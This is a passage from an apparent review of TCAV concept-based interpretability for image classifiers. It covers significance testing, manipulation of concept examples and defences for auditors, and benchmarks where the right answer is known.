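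The choice between the hard vote and the calibrated vote depends on what the score should measure. Once the concept vector is precise, the hard vote is better for measuring the share of zebra images for which the stripes concept supports the zebra prediction, because smoothing pulls the result towards 0.5. The calibrated vote is better for estimating a probability that reflects the uncertainty left by the concept examples. The usual t-test needs a set of scores from repeated runs, so a single smoothed score isn't enough.

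If an analyst computes the concept vector as a difference of means and has few examples, there is a good case for using one vector with a smooth vote. Averaging over runs makes more sense with an SVM and plenty of random photographs, provided each run is large and the analyst reports its size.

Neither approach corrects a badly chosen set of examples. In the bird experiment, some attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector computed from all the photographs with and without an attribute can partly represent the species. The experiment compared this vector with a species-balanced reference, computed by taking the contrast within each species and averaging the results. The two vectors often gave considerably different shares of positive sensitivity scores for the same attribute and class. For some of the smoothed methods, the error relative to the reference even rose slightly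 as the budget grew from 40 to 400 examples. The larger samples gave a more precise estimate of a vector that still mixed attribute and species.

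## Significance tests and what they establish

Kim and colleagues use a two-sided t-test to check whether a concept's average TCAV score differs from the neutral value of 0.5. If the scores from $s$ runs, typically 500, have mean $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $d$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{d/\sqrt{s}}$$

If the test rejects a mean of 0.5, they consider the concept related to the class prediction. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They set this number to 2, so $p$ must be below 0.025 at the 5% level.

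### Two null hypotheses

Later papers usually compare the scores with those of random CAVs instead. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs for each concept and train a group of random CAVs on pairs of random image sets. They compare the two groups' scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, and require $p$ below 0.01. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), which tests concepts extracted from image patches, also builds its control group by repeatedly comparing two random sets.

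The original null hypothesis is that the concept's mean score is 0.5, and the later one is that it equals the mean score of random CAVs. If a concept averages 0.60 in a layer where random CAVs average 0.65, the first test can indicate a positive influence and the second a negative one.

In theory, the TCAV scores of random CAVs should average 0.5. Suppose an analyst draws two random sets of equal size, A and B, from the same pool and uses the difference of their means as the CAV. Swapping A and B reverses the CAV, so every sensitivity score changes sign and a TCAV score of 0.7 becomes 0.3. Both orders are equally likely, so the expected score is 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues found that the average was often very close to this.

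The average score of random CAVs can still differ from 0.5 in a given layer. A sensitivity score of exactly zero counts as not positive, so if 10% of the zebra photographs have a zero gradient, the scores of a random CAV and its reverse add up to 0.9, and the expected score is 0.45. The average also depends on chance when the analyst uses few random sets. If every zebra photograph has the same gradient in a layer, the mean activations of three random sets might have dot products of 3, 2 and 1 with that gradient. Training the first set against the second, the first against the third and the second against the third then gives three positive differences, so all three random CAVs score 1. Training each pair in both orders would bring the average back to 0.5.

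If zero gradients cause the shift, random CAVs are the better baseline, because the concept's score has the same shift. If the shift comes from having too few random sets, comparing the concept's score with the random CAVs' scores adds an error that the original test doesn't have.

A mean of 0.5 also doesn't establish that the concept is irrelevant. As *SPACE* notes, a score of 0.5 means the concept has a positive effect on half the images and a negative effect on the other half. Those effects could be large. If stripes strongly raised the class score for horses photographed in grass and strongly lowered it for horses photographed in snow, neither version of the test would be likely to detect either effect.

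### The number of runs

The analyst decides how many CAVs to train, and with enough of them almost any difference becomes significant. Suppose a concept's scores average 0.02 above those of random CAVs, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. With $s$ runs per group, the test statistic is $t = 0.02 / (0.1\sqrt{2/s})$:

| Runs per group | $t$ | $p$ | Smallest difference significant at 5% |
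|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.094 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.16 | 0.028 |
| 500 | 3.16 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

The rows differ only in computing time, with the same concept, network and effect in each. In most experiments, a larger sample takes more work to collect and provides new information about the world, but here the analyst can get one by running a script overnight.

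The null hypothesis that the mean score is 0.5 is also almost certainly false. The mean score is determined by the set of striped photographs, the network and the procedure for drawing negative examples, and there is no reason to expect it to be exactly 0.5. A significant result with 500 runs therefore mainly shows that 500 runs were enough to detect the difference.

### What the runs have in common

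The t-test treats the runs as independent, but they usually share the same concept examples, so any peculiarity of those examples affects every run in the same way.

The effect on the error rate can be large. Let $\sigma_c^2$ be the variance in the mean score from one concept set to another, and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance from redrawing the negative examples. The average of $s$ runs with one concept set has variance

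$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{s}$$

The t-test estimates only the second term, which shrinks as the analyst adds runs. Suppose the concept is neutral on average over all the sets an analyst might collect, with $\sigma_c = 0.05$ and $\sigma_r = 0.1$. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, a test against 0.5 at the 5% level is significant 26% of the time with 10 runs, 49% with 30 and 86% with 500. Adding runs makes the test less reliable because the standard error falls while the error from the concept set stays the same.

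Comparing a concept's scores with those of random CAVs doesn't account for the choice of concept images. The random CAVs may use many different image sets, but the concept's runs all use the same one, and Welch's test estimates each group's uncertainty from the variation within that group. A significant result therefore means only that the score is stable when the analyst redraws the negative examples.

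The negative examples can overlap too. Wenkmann and Garreau drew the random examples for their image experiments from a pool of 1,000, so at the largest set size each image appears about 15 times across the 50 training sets. This is a reasonable way to measure how much the vector varies, but the average score depends on which 1,000 images are in the pool. The training data for random CAVs overlaps even more if the analyst reuses the random sets in different pairs. Thirty random sets form 435 pairs, but those pairs contain no more information than the 30 sets themselves.

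All runs also use the same network and the same photographs of the class. If a network's stripe vector raises the class score for half of all zebra photographs, the fraction measured on a sample of 50 has a standard error of 0.07 from the choice of photographs alone. The t-test ignores this variation as well, so its result applies only to those 50 photographs and that one trained network.

### Scores of exactly 0 or 1

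TCAV scores lie between 0 and 1, and in some layers they cluster at the two ends. When only linear steps follow a layer, every run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1.

A t-test can give absurd results when every run scores either 0 or 1. If nine runs score 1 and one scores 0, the mean is 0.9 and the 95% t-interval runs from 0.67 to 1.13, although no score can exceed 1. An exact binomial interval, which assumes only that each run independently gives a 0 or a 1, runs from 0.55 to 0.998. If all ten runs score 1, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the t-test is undefined.

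Non-normal scores are a smaller problem than the shared concept examples. With hundreds of independent runs, the mean is close to normally distributed even if the individual scores aren't, so the t-test is usually adequate. But the mean doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs. A concept that scores 0.5 in every run has the same mean as one that alternates between 0 and 1, but in the second case the direction of the vector's effect depends entirely on the negative examples.

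### Counting the tests

An analyst who tests 20 concepts on 10 classes in 5 layers performs 1,000 tests. If every null hypothesis is true and the tests are valid, about 50 will be significant at the 5% level. Dividing 5% by 2, as Kim and colleagues do, would reduce this to about 25, and the 1% threshold that Nicolson and colleagues use would reduce it to about 10. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,000 tests would require $p$ below 0.00005.

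These false positives can look like a real pattern. All the tests of "striped" in one layer use the same vectors, so if those vectors happen to point towards outdoor scenes, stripes may seem important for several animals at once.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive, which is strict for an analyst screening many concepts. A common alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. An analyst who reports 40 concepts at a rate of 10% should expect about four of them to be false positives.

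Either correction has to cover every test the analyst ran, including unreported ones, but it cannot fix invalid $p$-values. When the standard error is several times too small, a neutral concept can have a $p$-value of one in a million and remain significant after any reasonable correction.

### A significant vector with the wrong label

A valid test with a suitable correction would still compare a concept vector only with random vectors, which are a weak baseline. Concept examples may share more than their label, such as being close-ups, coming from one website or showing objects on a white background, and random images don't share these features. A significant score is therefore evidence that something about the concept examples matters to the class, though not necessarily the concept itself.

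Entanglement between concepts can produce a statistically significant score, as it did for "red" and striped triangles in the Elements dataset. A significance test also can't establish how a network uses a concept when different layers give conflicting scores, as they did for the ruler concept in the skin-lesion network.

A more demanding baseline would use images that share the concept images' incidental features. To test whether stripes matter, an analyst could compare close-ups of striped cloth with close-ups of plain, dotted and checked cloth from the same collection. If plain cloth gets the same high score for "zebra", the stripes aren't responsible for the score.

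### False positives on unrelated classes

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* measures how often the t-test finds an effect where none seems likely. It introduces robust concept activation vectors (RCAV), which change both the score and the test. RCAV calculates an image's sensitivity by taking a step of fixed length along the vector and measuring how much the class probability changes. This captures nonlinear effects that a gradient misses.

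To test significance, RCAV shuffles the labels that mark which images show the concept. It trains a new vector on the shuffled labels, computes that vector's score for the class and repeats this 500 times. The $p$-value is the share of shuffled-label vectors whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's score.

The experiments cover five layers spread across GoogLeNet. They pair textures with the class "great white shark" and colours with the class "apron", combinations that seem unrelated. TCAV with its t-test gave significant results in every case, before and after correction for multiple tests. RCAV gave significant results in 13% of the texture tests and 5% of the colour tests before correction, and in none after correction.

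Since RCAV differs from TCAV in two ways, the paper also tries each score with each test. These are the uncorrected false-positive rates for textures and sharks:

| Baseline and test | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Vectors in random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Changing the test reduces the rate more, and the new score reduces it further. But all the percentages are consistent with a total of only 15 tests, the number that three textures in five layers would give. If so, 13% is two significant results, and a valid test at the 5% level would give two or more about one time in six.

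It is also uncertain whether these are false positives. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* acknowledges that nobody knows whether GoogLeNet is sensitive to texture when it classifies sharks. It could be, because a step towards "striped" may raise the probabilities of striped animals and so lower the shark's. The 100% rate may partly reflect real but unimportant effects, which a t-test will detect given enough runs.

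The paper attributes the difference to the null scores, which aren't normally distributed and vary more than the t-test assumes. I think the variance matters more. The t-test divides by the standard error of a mean, while the permutation test compares the concept with the full spread of meaningless vectors. Suppose a concept averages 0.7 over 500 runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and random vectors average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Welch's test gives $t = 16.6$, which is highly significant. But if the random scores are roughly normal, 42% of them are at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's score, so the concept would not be significant in a permutation test with the same spread.

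Permutation tests assume that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that if the concept makes no difference, any assignment of labels to images is as likely as any other. This assumption fails if the concept examples come from a different source than the other images, and the test may then detect the source. The test also lacks power near the output. In a layer followed only by linear steps, every vector scores 0 or 1, so every shuffled vector ties with the concept and the $p$-value is always 1. A score based on magnitudes would avoid these ties.

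The number of shuffles limits how small a $p$-value can be. With 500 shuffles and the usual convention of counting the real labelling as one more, the minimum is 1/501, or about 0.002. That is small enough to correct for five layers, but correcting for 1,000 tests with Bonferroni would take about 20,000 shuffles per test. RCAV avoids some of this computation by stopping a test as soon as its result can no longer become significant.

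### Tests that control the error rate

Other researchers replace the TCAV score with a quantity that is easier to test. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019) replaces some of an input's features with values drawn from an uninformative distribution and tests whether the prediction changes more than expected. The method controls the false discovery rate at a level the user sets, but it tests input features rather than concepts.

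Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, extend this kind of guarantee to concepts. They take a set of concept vectors, either CAVs or text embeddings from a model that links images and text, and measure how much of each concept an image contains by the dot product of its activations with the vector. They then test one of three null hypotheses:

- **Global:** across all images, the prediction is independent of the amount of the concept.
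- **Global conditional:** the prediction is independent of the concept once the amounts of all the other concepts are known. "Stick" may be associated with the prediction "dog" but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known.
- **Local conditional:** for one image, fixing the amount of the concept as well as some other concepts doesn't change the distribution of predictions.

The tests work like a betting game. The analyst starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis in each round, so that

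$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t \kappa_t)$$

where $v_t$ is the fraction staked and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. In the global test, each round uses two new images and swaps their concept amounts. If the prediction and the concept are independent, the swapped pairs look just like the originals and the average payoff is zero. If they are dependent, a function learned from earlier rounds can tell the two apart and the bet tends to win.

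The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, or 20 at the 5% level. If the analyst stakes half the wealth each time and the payoff is 0.4, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.2, so 17 wins in a row are enough. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The analyst can therefore look at the results after every image and stop at any time. Doing so would invalidate an ordinary t-test.

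The analyst can also use the final wealth to correct for testing several concepts. With 20 concepts and a false discovery rate of 5%, the highest wealth is compared with $20/0.05 = 400$, the second highest with 200 and the third highest with 133. If the three highest values are 500, 250 and 100, the analyst reports two concepts. The 5% limit holds for any dependence between the tests, which is useful because they share images and a network.

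Teneggi and Sulam checked the tests on simulated data with known answers. In the global test, the rejection rate stayed below 5% when there was no effect, and stronger effects took fewer samples to detect. The researchers rank concepts by this speed, though they have not yet proved that their tests always detect stronger effects sooner. With a linear kernel, one of its two settings, the conditional test never detected the effect, however strong it was, so a concept that fails the test may still matter.

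The conditional tests also need samples from the distribution of one concept, or of the activations, given other concepts. Teneggi and Sulam estimate these distributions from data, which is practical for about 20 concepts. The error guarantee assumes that the samples follow the true distributions, so a poor estimate can produce false positives. None of the tests checks whether a vector represents the concept it is named after, so if the "striped" vector really represents close-ups, the error guarantee applies to close-ups.

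Testing for independence also differs from measuring sensitivity, as TCAV does. Suppose a class score equals the activity of one unit and the concept vector points along another unit. The sensitivity score is zero on every image, but if the two units tend to be active together, the global test will reject independence. The concept then helps predict the network's output, although changing the concept would have no effect on that output. The conditional test can remove this association only if the analyst's list includes the concepts that explain it.

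### A protocol for reporting TCAV scores

An analyst who wants to keep the TCAV score can fix many of these problems by changing the design:

1. **Resample both sets of examples.** Draw several separate concept sets and several batches of negative examples for each. Average the scores within each concept set and treat the averages as the data.
2. **Treat random images the same way.** Use random sets as if they were concepts, with the same sizes and numbers of batches. If possible, take them from the same source as the concept examples.
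3. **Report the effect and its interval.** Decide beforehand which difference from the baseline would matter, such as 0.1, and check whether the whole interval lies beyond it.
4. **Correct for every test.** Count all concepts and classes, including the ones left out of the final report.
5. **Require agreement across layers.** Choose the layers in advance and require an effect in the same direction in each.

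Suppose an analyst has 600 photographs of stripes and divides them into ten sets of 60. Each set gets 30 batches of negative examples, for 300 runs. If the ten set averages have a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.78. Treating the 300 runs as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.12, would give an interval from 0.71 to 0.73, which is far too narrow.

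Few concepts have 600 examples. With only 50, the analyst can use bootstrapping, which means drawing new sets of 50 from them with replacement. This includes some of the uncertainty from the concept set, but the resampled vectors are noisier than the original, which tends to pull the scores towards 0.5. The resulting interval is therefore approximate, and it can't reveal a peculiarity that all 50 examples share. For a difference of means, the standard deviations from *α-TCAV* cover the uncertainty from both sets without resampling.

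If an analyst counts a concept only when it is significant in all five layers, they don't have to correct for the number of layers, because a false claim requires a false positive in every layer where the concept has no effect. The 1,000 tests become 200 claims, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025. If the baseline is exactly 0.5, the striped example has $t = 8.7$ with ten concept sets and a $p$-value of about 0.00001, so it would pass if the other layers gave similar results.

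This rule will miss concepts that affect the prediction in only some layers. To report these concepts, an analyst should correct for all 1,000 tests and show the scores from every layer, including scores that indicate the opposite effect.

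## Deliberate and accidental changes to the concept examples

The concept examples may all share a peculiarity by accident, because of where the photographs came from, or because someone added it deliberately. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, call the concept examples a single point of failure. Altering a zebra photograph changes only the explanation for that photograph, whereas altering the striped images can change the "striped" score for zebras, tigers and every other class, in every network that analysts test with those images.

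Extra runs and extra zebra photographs don't help, because they leave the concept examples unchanged and only make a false result look more certain.

### Who could alter the examples

Researchers reuse concept sets, so the supplier of a shared set, or anyone who can edit the stored files, could affect many studies at once. The supplier may not know which networks people will test, however. A company under audit might also offer the auditor its own examples, especially in fields such as medicine, where expert labels are scarce. The company knows the network, but its images would affect the audit only if the auditor accepted them.

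In the scenario that Brown and Kvinge describe, the party must be able to change the images, before or after the analyst collects them, and must have a copy of the network or a similar one. It doesn't have to control the network's training, the negative examples or the class photographs. In their example, the owner of a sound stop-sign classifier might withdraw it if red seemed unimportant to its decisions or blue sky seemed important. A company under audit would more likely want to make a biased model look sound, for example by making gender seem irrelevant to its decisions.

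A company that wants a particular score might not have to alter any images, because it could select concept examples that give that score. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) describes a similar risk, biased sampling, in which a model's producer explains the model with a selected subset of its training data. Two collections of chair photographs gave nearly perpendicular vectors even though neither was chosen to manipulate the result, so a company may well be able to find unaltered photographs that give the score it wants.

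### Stripes that matter less for zebras

Brown and Kvinge altered photographs of stripes so slightly that the changes were barely visible. They then trained vectors for an Inception network against 70 separate sets of random images. Their score is the average sensitivity over the zebra images, not the share of positive signs. They made several altered versions of the striped set, so the last column gives a range:

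| Layer | Original images | Images with random noise | Deliberately altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.19 to 0.35 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.18 to 0.44 |

Every altered set lowered the score in all four layers, and the scores varied too little across the 70 negative sets for an unlucky choice of random images to explain the drop. The averages stayed above zero, so stripes still raised the zebra score, but by less. The ordinary TCAV score ignores the size of the effect, so it might have changed less, but He and colleagues raised it sharply in one layer by altering images of dots.

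Brown and Kvinge also made irrelevant concepts look important. After they altered images of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures, all three concepts seemed to matter for the class "honeycomb" in every layer. When they trained a concept vector to separate stripes from dots, altering the striped images made dots look far more important than stripes for the class "zebra". The size of the effect depended on the class, concept and layer. For example, altering images of scales lowered the apparent importance of "scaly" for several kinds of snake, but only marginally for green snakes in one layer.

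The alterations partly carried over to other networks. Brown and Kvinge took striped images they had altered using the Inception network and tested them on MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer. The zebra score fell significantly in all three MobileNetV2 layers and in four of the five transformer blocks. This test covered only stripes and zebras, so it's unclear how often alterations to images of other concepts would carry over.

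The same altered images also distorted the results of a second method, faceted feature visualization, which draws what a neuron responds to while steering the drawing towards a concept. Two runs with different unaltered images of stripes produced drawings that differed by 0.26 on a measure of visual difference, while the altered images produced drawings that differed from those by 1.34 and 1.39. Both methods rely on a concept vector, so an analyst wouldn't have detected the problem by checking whether they agreed.

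Random noise did much less damage than deliberate changes in most layers, and averaging helps to explain why. Suppose each of 40 images moves a distance $r$ in the layer. The mean of the concept examples moves by the full $r$ if all 40 move the same way, but only by about $r/\sqrt{40} = 0.16r$ if their directions are unrelated. Noise can also push the images in a shared direction, because it makes every concept image grainy while the negative examples stay clean. That may be why the score fell from 0.90 to 0.62 in one layer.

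### The worst case for a vector

Schnoor and colleagues suggest in *Concept activation vectors* that the negative examples may be another weak point, because analysts choose them almost arbitrarily. To illustrate the worst case, they directly manipulated a vector in one layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs of objects and animals. They could shift the sensitivity scores of three classes towards positive or negative values, which changed the TCAV scores.

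This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a layer usually has far more units than the network has classes, which leaves room for vectors with many different combinations of signs. Schnoor and colleagues didn't produce any images that would lead to the manipulated vector, and they leave a general study of robustness to future work. Brown and Kvinge's results are better evidence of what someone could do by changing the examples.

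### Missing and unrelated images

Accidental changes are more common than sabotage, and their effects seem milder. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, Martin (2019) removed photographs one at a time from a set of 34 concept examples of stripes. The difference of means hardly changed, with most cosine similarities to the original vector at about 0.999. The SVM was more sensitive, because removing any of the 20 photographs that determined its boundary could change the vector and the score. Removing any of the other 14 had no effect.

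Martin then removed 10, 20 or 30 photographs at random. With both logistic regression and the difference of means, the TCAV scores for zebras stayed in a fairly narrow range, even with only four photographs left, and the lowest cosine similarity was about 0.75. For "grassland", tested on lions, the lowest similarity was about 0.6 and the scores varied more. Martin suspects this is because grassland scenes are less alike than stripes, and the grassland activations did lie farther from their mean.

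He also added unrelated photographs to the concept set. Scores from the difference of means again varied least, but scores generally drifted towards 0.51, the average for random CAVs, as the number of unrelated photographs rose from 10 to 50. Unrelated photographs shorten the difference of means, just as stripes among the negative examples do, so sampling error matters more. With 34 photographs of stripes and 50 that resemble the negative examples, the vector keeps only 34/84, or 40%, of its expected length.

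*Visual-TCAV* (2024) ran similar tests on "striped" and "steeple" with its own score, which estimates how much a concept contributes to a prediction. Cutting the concept sets from 120 and 75 images to 30 changed the score by less than 0.01 on average. Adding 30 random images to 30 concept examples raised the score slightly. The tests covered one layer of one network.

Elisha and colleagues cite Martin's work to justify using the difference of means, as does *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026), which studies networks that predict where species live. But removing images or adding unrelated ones is a mild test, because the errors mostly point in different directions. The difference of means weights every image equally, so it offers no special protection if someone shifts them all the same way.

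Neither Martin nor *Visual-TCAV* tested compression or cropping, which websites often apply to photographs. Their effect probably depends on whether the negative examples were processed the same way. If only the striped photographs are heavily compressed, the vector for "striped" can partly represent compression artifacts.

### Adversarial TCAV

In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) change the examples slightly to make the vectors more stable. They adjust both the concept images and the random inputs that serve as negative examples, so that the network becomes more confident in the class it already predicts for each one. This is meant to push the two groups apart. They then fit ten classifiers to different random inputs and average the results. A second version also replaces the random activations with ones perpendicular to those of the concept examples, so that the two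 groups can't overlap.

The researchers measured recall, not TCAV scores. They ranked test images by sensitivity to a concept and checked how many images of the relevant classes they retrieved, such as two kinds of shark for "fins". The table gives the mean recall and standard deviation over 50 random seeds, in percent:

| Network and concept | Ordinary vector | Adjusted examples | Adjusted and perpendicular |
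|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fins | 18.4 ± 11.1 | 76.8 ± 3.4 | 79.7 ± 3.5 |
| VGG16, tail | 51.9 ± 20.9 | 80.6 ± 6.4 | 67.1 ± 12.9 |
| VGG16, fur | 42.9 ± 10.6 | 56.4 ± 4.0 | 51.0 ± 7.4 |
| ResNet18, fins | 43.9 ± 19.3 | 62.3 ± 6.0 | 66.5 ± 12.3 |
| ResNet18, tail | 67.3 ± 14.8 | 77.1 ± 4.2 | 72.9 ± 6.7 |
| ResNet18, fur | 56.1 ± 17.9 | 71.8 ± 4.6 | 76.9 ± 8.1 |
| AlexNet, fins | 36.9 ± 22.2 | 64.7 ± 11.0 | 65.6 ± 7.6 |
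| AlexNet, tail | 41.8 ± 14.6 | 60.1 ± 5.2 | 47.3 ± 11.1 |

The paper also has a result for fur in AlexNet, but all its numbers are identical to those for VGG16, so it is probably a copying error.

Both versions had higher recall and varied less than the ordinary vector, but the perpendicular step doesn't seem to cause the stability. It increased the standard deviation in seven of the eight rows, as Soni and colleagues partly acknowledge. In their abstract, they say that an approach that includes this step reduced the deviation for "tail" in VGG16 from 20.85 to 6.4, but 6.4 is the result without the step.

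Averaging may explain most of the improvement in stability. The mean of ten independent vectors has a standard deviation $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times smaller than a single vector's. In the table, combining adjusted examples with averaging reduced the standard deviation of recall by a factor of 3.1 on average. Recall doesn't have to vary in proportion to the vector, so the match could be a coincidence. Comparing the method with an average of ten ordinary vectors would show how much of the improvement comes from averaging.

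Changes that raise recall may also make the examples represent the concept less well. If the network already classifies a photograph of a fin as a shark, altering the photograph to make the network more confident moves the example towards "shark". The resulting vector would retrieve more sharks, but it would be a worse test of whether fins matter to the network.

Despite its name, Adversarial TCAV hasn't been tested against tampering with concept examples. Soni and colleagues altered the test images and found that these images stayed closer to Adversarial TCAV's vectors than to ordinary ones. An analyst who received altered images of stripes and used the method would adjust them further.

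### Defences for an auditor

**Provenance records** are the simplest defence. An analyst can note where each image came from and store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, which changes if anyone edits the image. Fingerprints can reveal changes to a shared set after publication, but they can't detect changes made before they were recorded or a biased selection of genuine photographs.

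An independent set of concept examples gives stronger protection against tampering by a company under audit. If the auditor collects the images and keeps them private, the company can't alter or select them. The auditor still has to trust the original source and may struggle to find enough examples. A few dozen skin-lesion images with expert labels, for example, are much harder to replace than photographs of stripes.

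**Using several separate sources** makes it harder for one altered set to determine the result. Suppose three unaltered sets give scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and two altered ones give 0.15 and 0.10. The mean is 0.56, but the median is still 0.80. This works only if most sources are sound and their errors are independent, so five sets copied from the same collection count as one source.

Comparing the vectors is less useful for detecting tampering. The ADE20k and Pascal vectors differed greatly without any tampering, so low similarity doesn't indicate an attack. An auditor could first measure how much vectors and scores differ between random halves of each source. A much larger difference between sources would be a reason to inspect the images, though it wouldn't show which set is wrong or whether anyone acted deliberately.

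*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes combining explanations from several methods, since an attacker may have targeted only one. Concept-based methods would need to use different concept examples, because the same altered images could otherwise mislead all of them, as they misled both TCAV and faceted feature visualization.

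Visualizing the vector doesn't reliably reveal tampering either. Brown and Kvinge generated images that strongly match the original and altered vectors for stripes, honeycombs and scales. The images for the altered vectors were still recognizable as the concepts, though their colours were unnatural. An analyst without the original images for comparison might not recognize the colours as a sign of tampering.

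### Altered inputs and misleading models

Some robustness tests alter the images being explained but not the concept examples. Kim and colleagues altered images so that a network misclassified them as zebras, and found that the altered images' TCAV scores for stripes were distributed differently from those of real zebras. They suggest using such differences as an alert. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that their region-based scores for handwritten digits still closely tracked the true share of images with a concept, even when they altered every test image. Neither result shows what happens if someone has altered the concept examples, and Kim and colleagues' alert works only if the "striped" vector is trustworthy.

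A developer can also change the model. Baniecki and Biecek describe attacks that retrain a network to change its explanations while keeping its predictions nearly the same. Backdoors change both the model and its inputs; for example, a hidden pattern in an image can trigger a misleading explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews cases in which SHAP and LIME, two common methods for rating input features, made a discriminatory model look fair. These attacks targeted methods other than TCAV, so they don't show how easily a developer could mislead a concept audit.

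If someone has altered only the concept examples, an auditor can defend against this by using clean ones, which can produce a different result from the same network. But if the developer has trained the network to produce misleading results, clean examples from several sources could all lead to the same false result. The auditor would then have to test the network's behaviour directly, for example by removing the stripes from zebra photographs and checking whether the predictions change.

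## Testing the method where the right answer is known

Nobody knows how much stripes matter to an ordinary network's "zebra" score, so nobody can say whether a TCAV score of 0.8 is right. A score's agreement with common sense is only weak evidence that it is right, because an audit is supposed to find where a network doesn't work as common sense suggests. To test the method, researchers build cases where they know all or part of the answer beforehand.

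### Captions of varying reliability

Kim and colleagues took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a word at the bottom of each. The noise level was the percentage of captions in which a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct one. At 100% noise, the captions carried practically no information. The researchers trained four networks at different noise levels, including 0% and 100%.

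The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to find out which cue it used. They concluded that a network relied on the image if its accuracy stayed high and on the caption if its accuracy fell. They then learned one vector from photographs of each class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

For cabs, the networks used the image more than the caption at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the image was high. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the image. Accuracy without captions and the image's TCAV score both rose with the noise level.

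Kim and colleagues also showed saliency maps from two of the networks to 50 people recruited online, who rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. Participants identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. But they didn't rate any TCAV results, so the study doesn't show that people would have done better with TCAV.

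The construction fixes only how reliable the captions are. Which cue a network uses is an inference from its accuracy, and that inference can fail. Suppose a network adds up its evidence for each class as

$$\text{score} = \text{image} + 3 \times \text{caption}$$

where each cue is 1 for the class it points to and 0 for the others. Without captions, the correct class still scores 1 and the others 0, so accuracy stays at 100% although the caption has three times the weight. TCAV wouldn't reveal this either, because both cues have positive sensitivity and would get a score of 1. Photographs with conflicting cues would be more informative. This network would classify a cab labelled "cucumber" as a cucumber, by 3 to 1.

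### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a larger test called BAM (earlier BIM). They cut ten kinds of object out of photographs, including dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, including bedrooms and bamboo forests. The dataset has 100,000 images, 1,000 for each pairing of object and scene, so knowing the object doesn't help in guessing the scene.

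They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed each part of the image in turn:

| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the caption experiment provides, because each network fails completely without its own cue and performs just as well without the other one.

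An explanation method should therefore rate dogs as more important in the object network than in the scene network. To test TCAV, Yang and Kim learned a "dog" vector from 100 images with a pasted dog and 100 scenes without objects. They averaged the scores over the layers that passed a t-test, then subtracted one network's score from the other's. TCAV gave the largest difference of the methods they tested, just ahead of Grad-CAM, a saliency method.

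A large difference doesn't guarantee that either score is right. If dogs had no effect in the scene network, their TCAV score there should be about 0.5. A score of 0 would mean that dogs lower the class score on every image, yet it would produce a larger difference and so a better benchmark result. Yang and Kim's two other measures count how often a method marks an irrelevant object as important. They need a separate explanation for each image, so they don't apply to TCAV.

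A second series used ten scene networks. Bamboo forests always had a dog, and the number of scene classes with dogs rose from one to ten across the networks. Yang and Kim reasoned that dogs should matter less as they become more common, and checked this by removing the dogs from the bamboo forests. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points in the six networks where dogs appeared in one to six classes, and by at most 2 points in the other four.

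So the accuracies divide the networks into two groups and don't confirm a gradual decline. The reasoning is also incomplete, because a missing dog is informative too. As long as at least one class has no dogs, a picture without a dog can't be a bamboo forest, whether one class has dogs or nine do. TCAV tracked the drops in accuracy more closely than any other method, but a method could achieve a high correlation just by separating the two groups.

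### Synthetic images with a fixed class rule

Nicolson and colleagues wanted a dataset they could use to test whether a network represents a concept, whether it uses the concept, and how it represents correlated concepts. They argue that BAM isn't suitable for the last two tests, because it is hard to establish how the concepts in real photographs relate to the classes or to each other. They could have used CLEVR, a dataset of rendered 3D shapes, for all three, but rendering the images took too long.

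In Elements, their own dataset, researchers control seven properties of each object, including its size and brightness, and write the class rule themselves.

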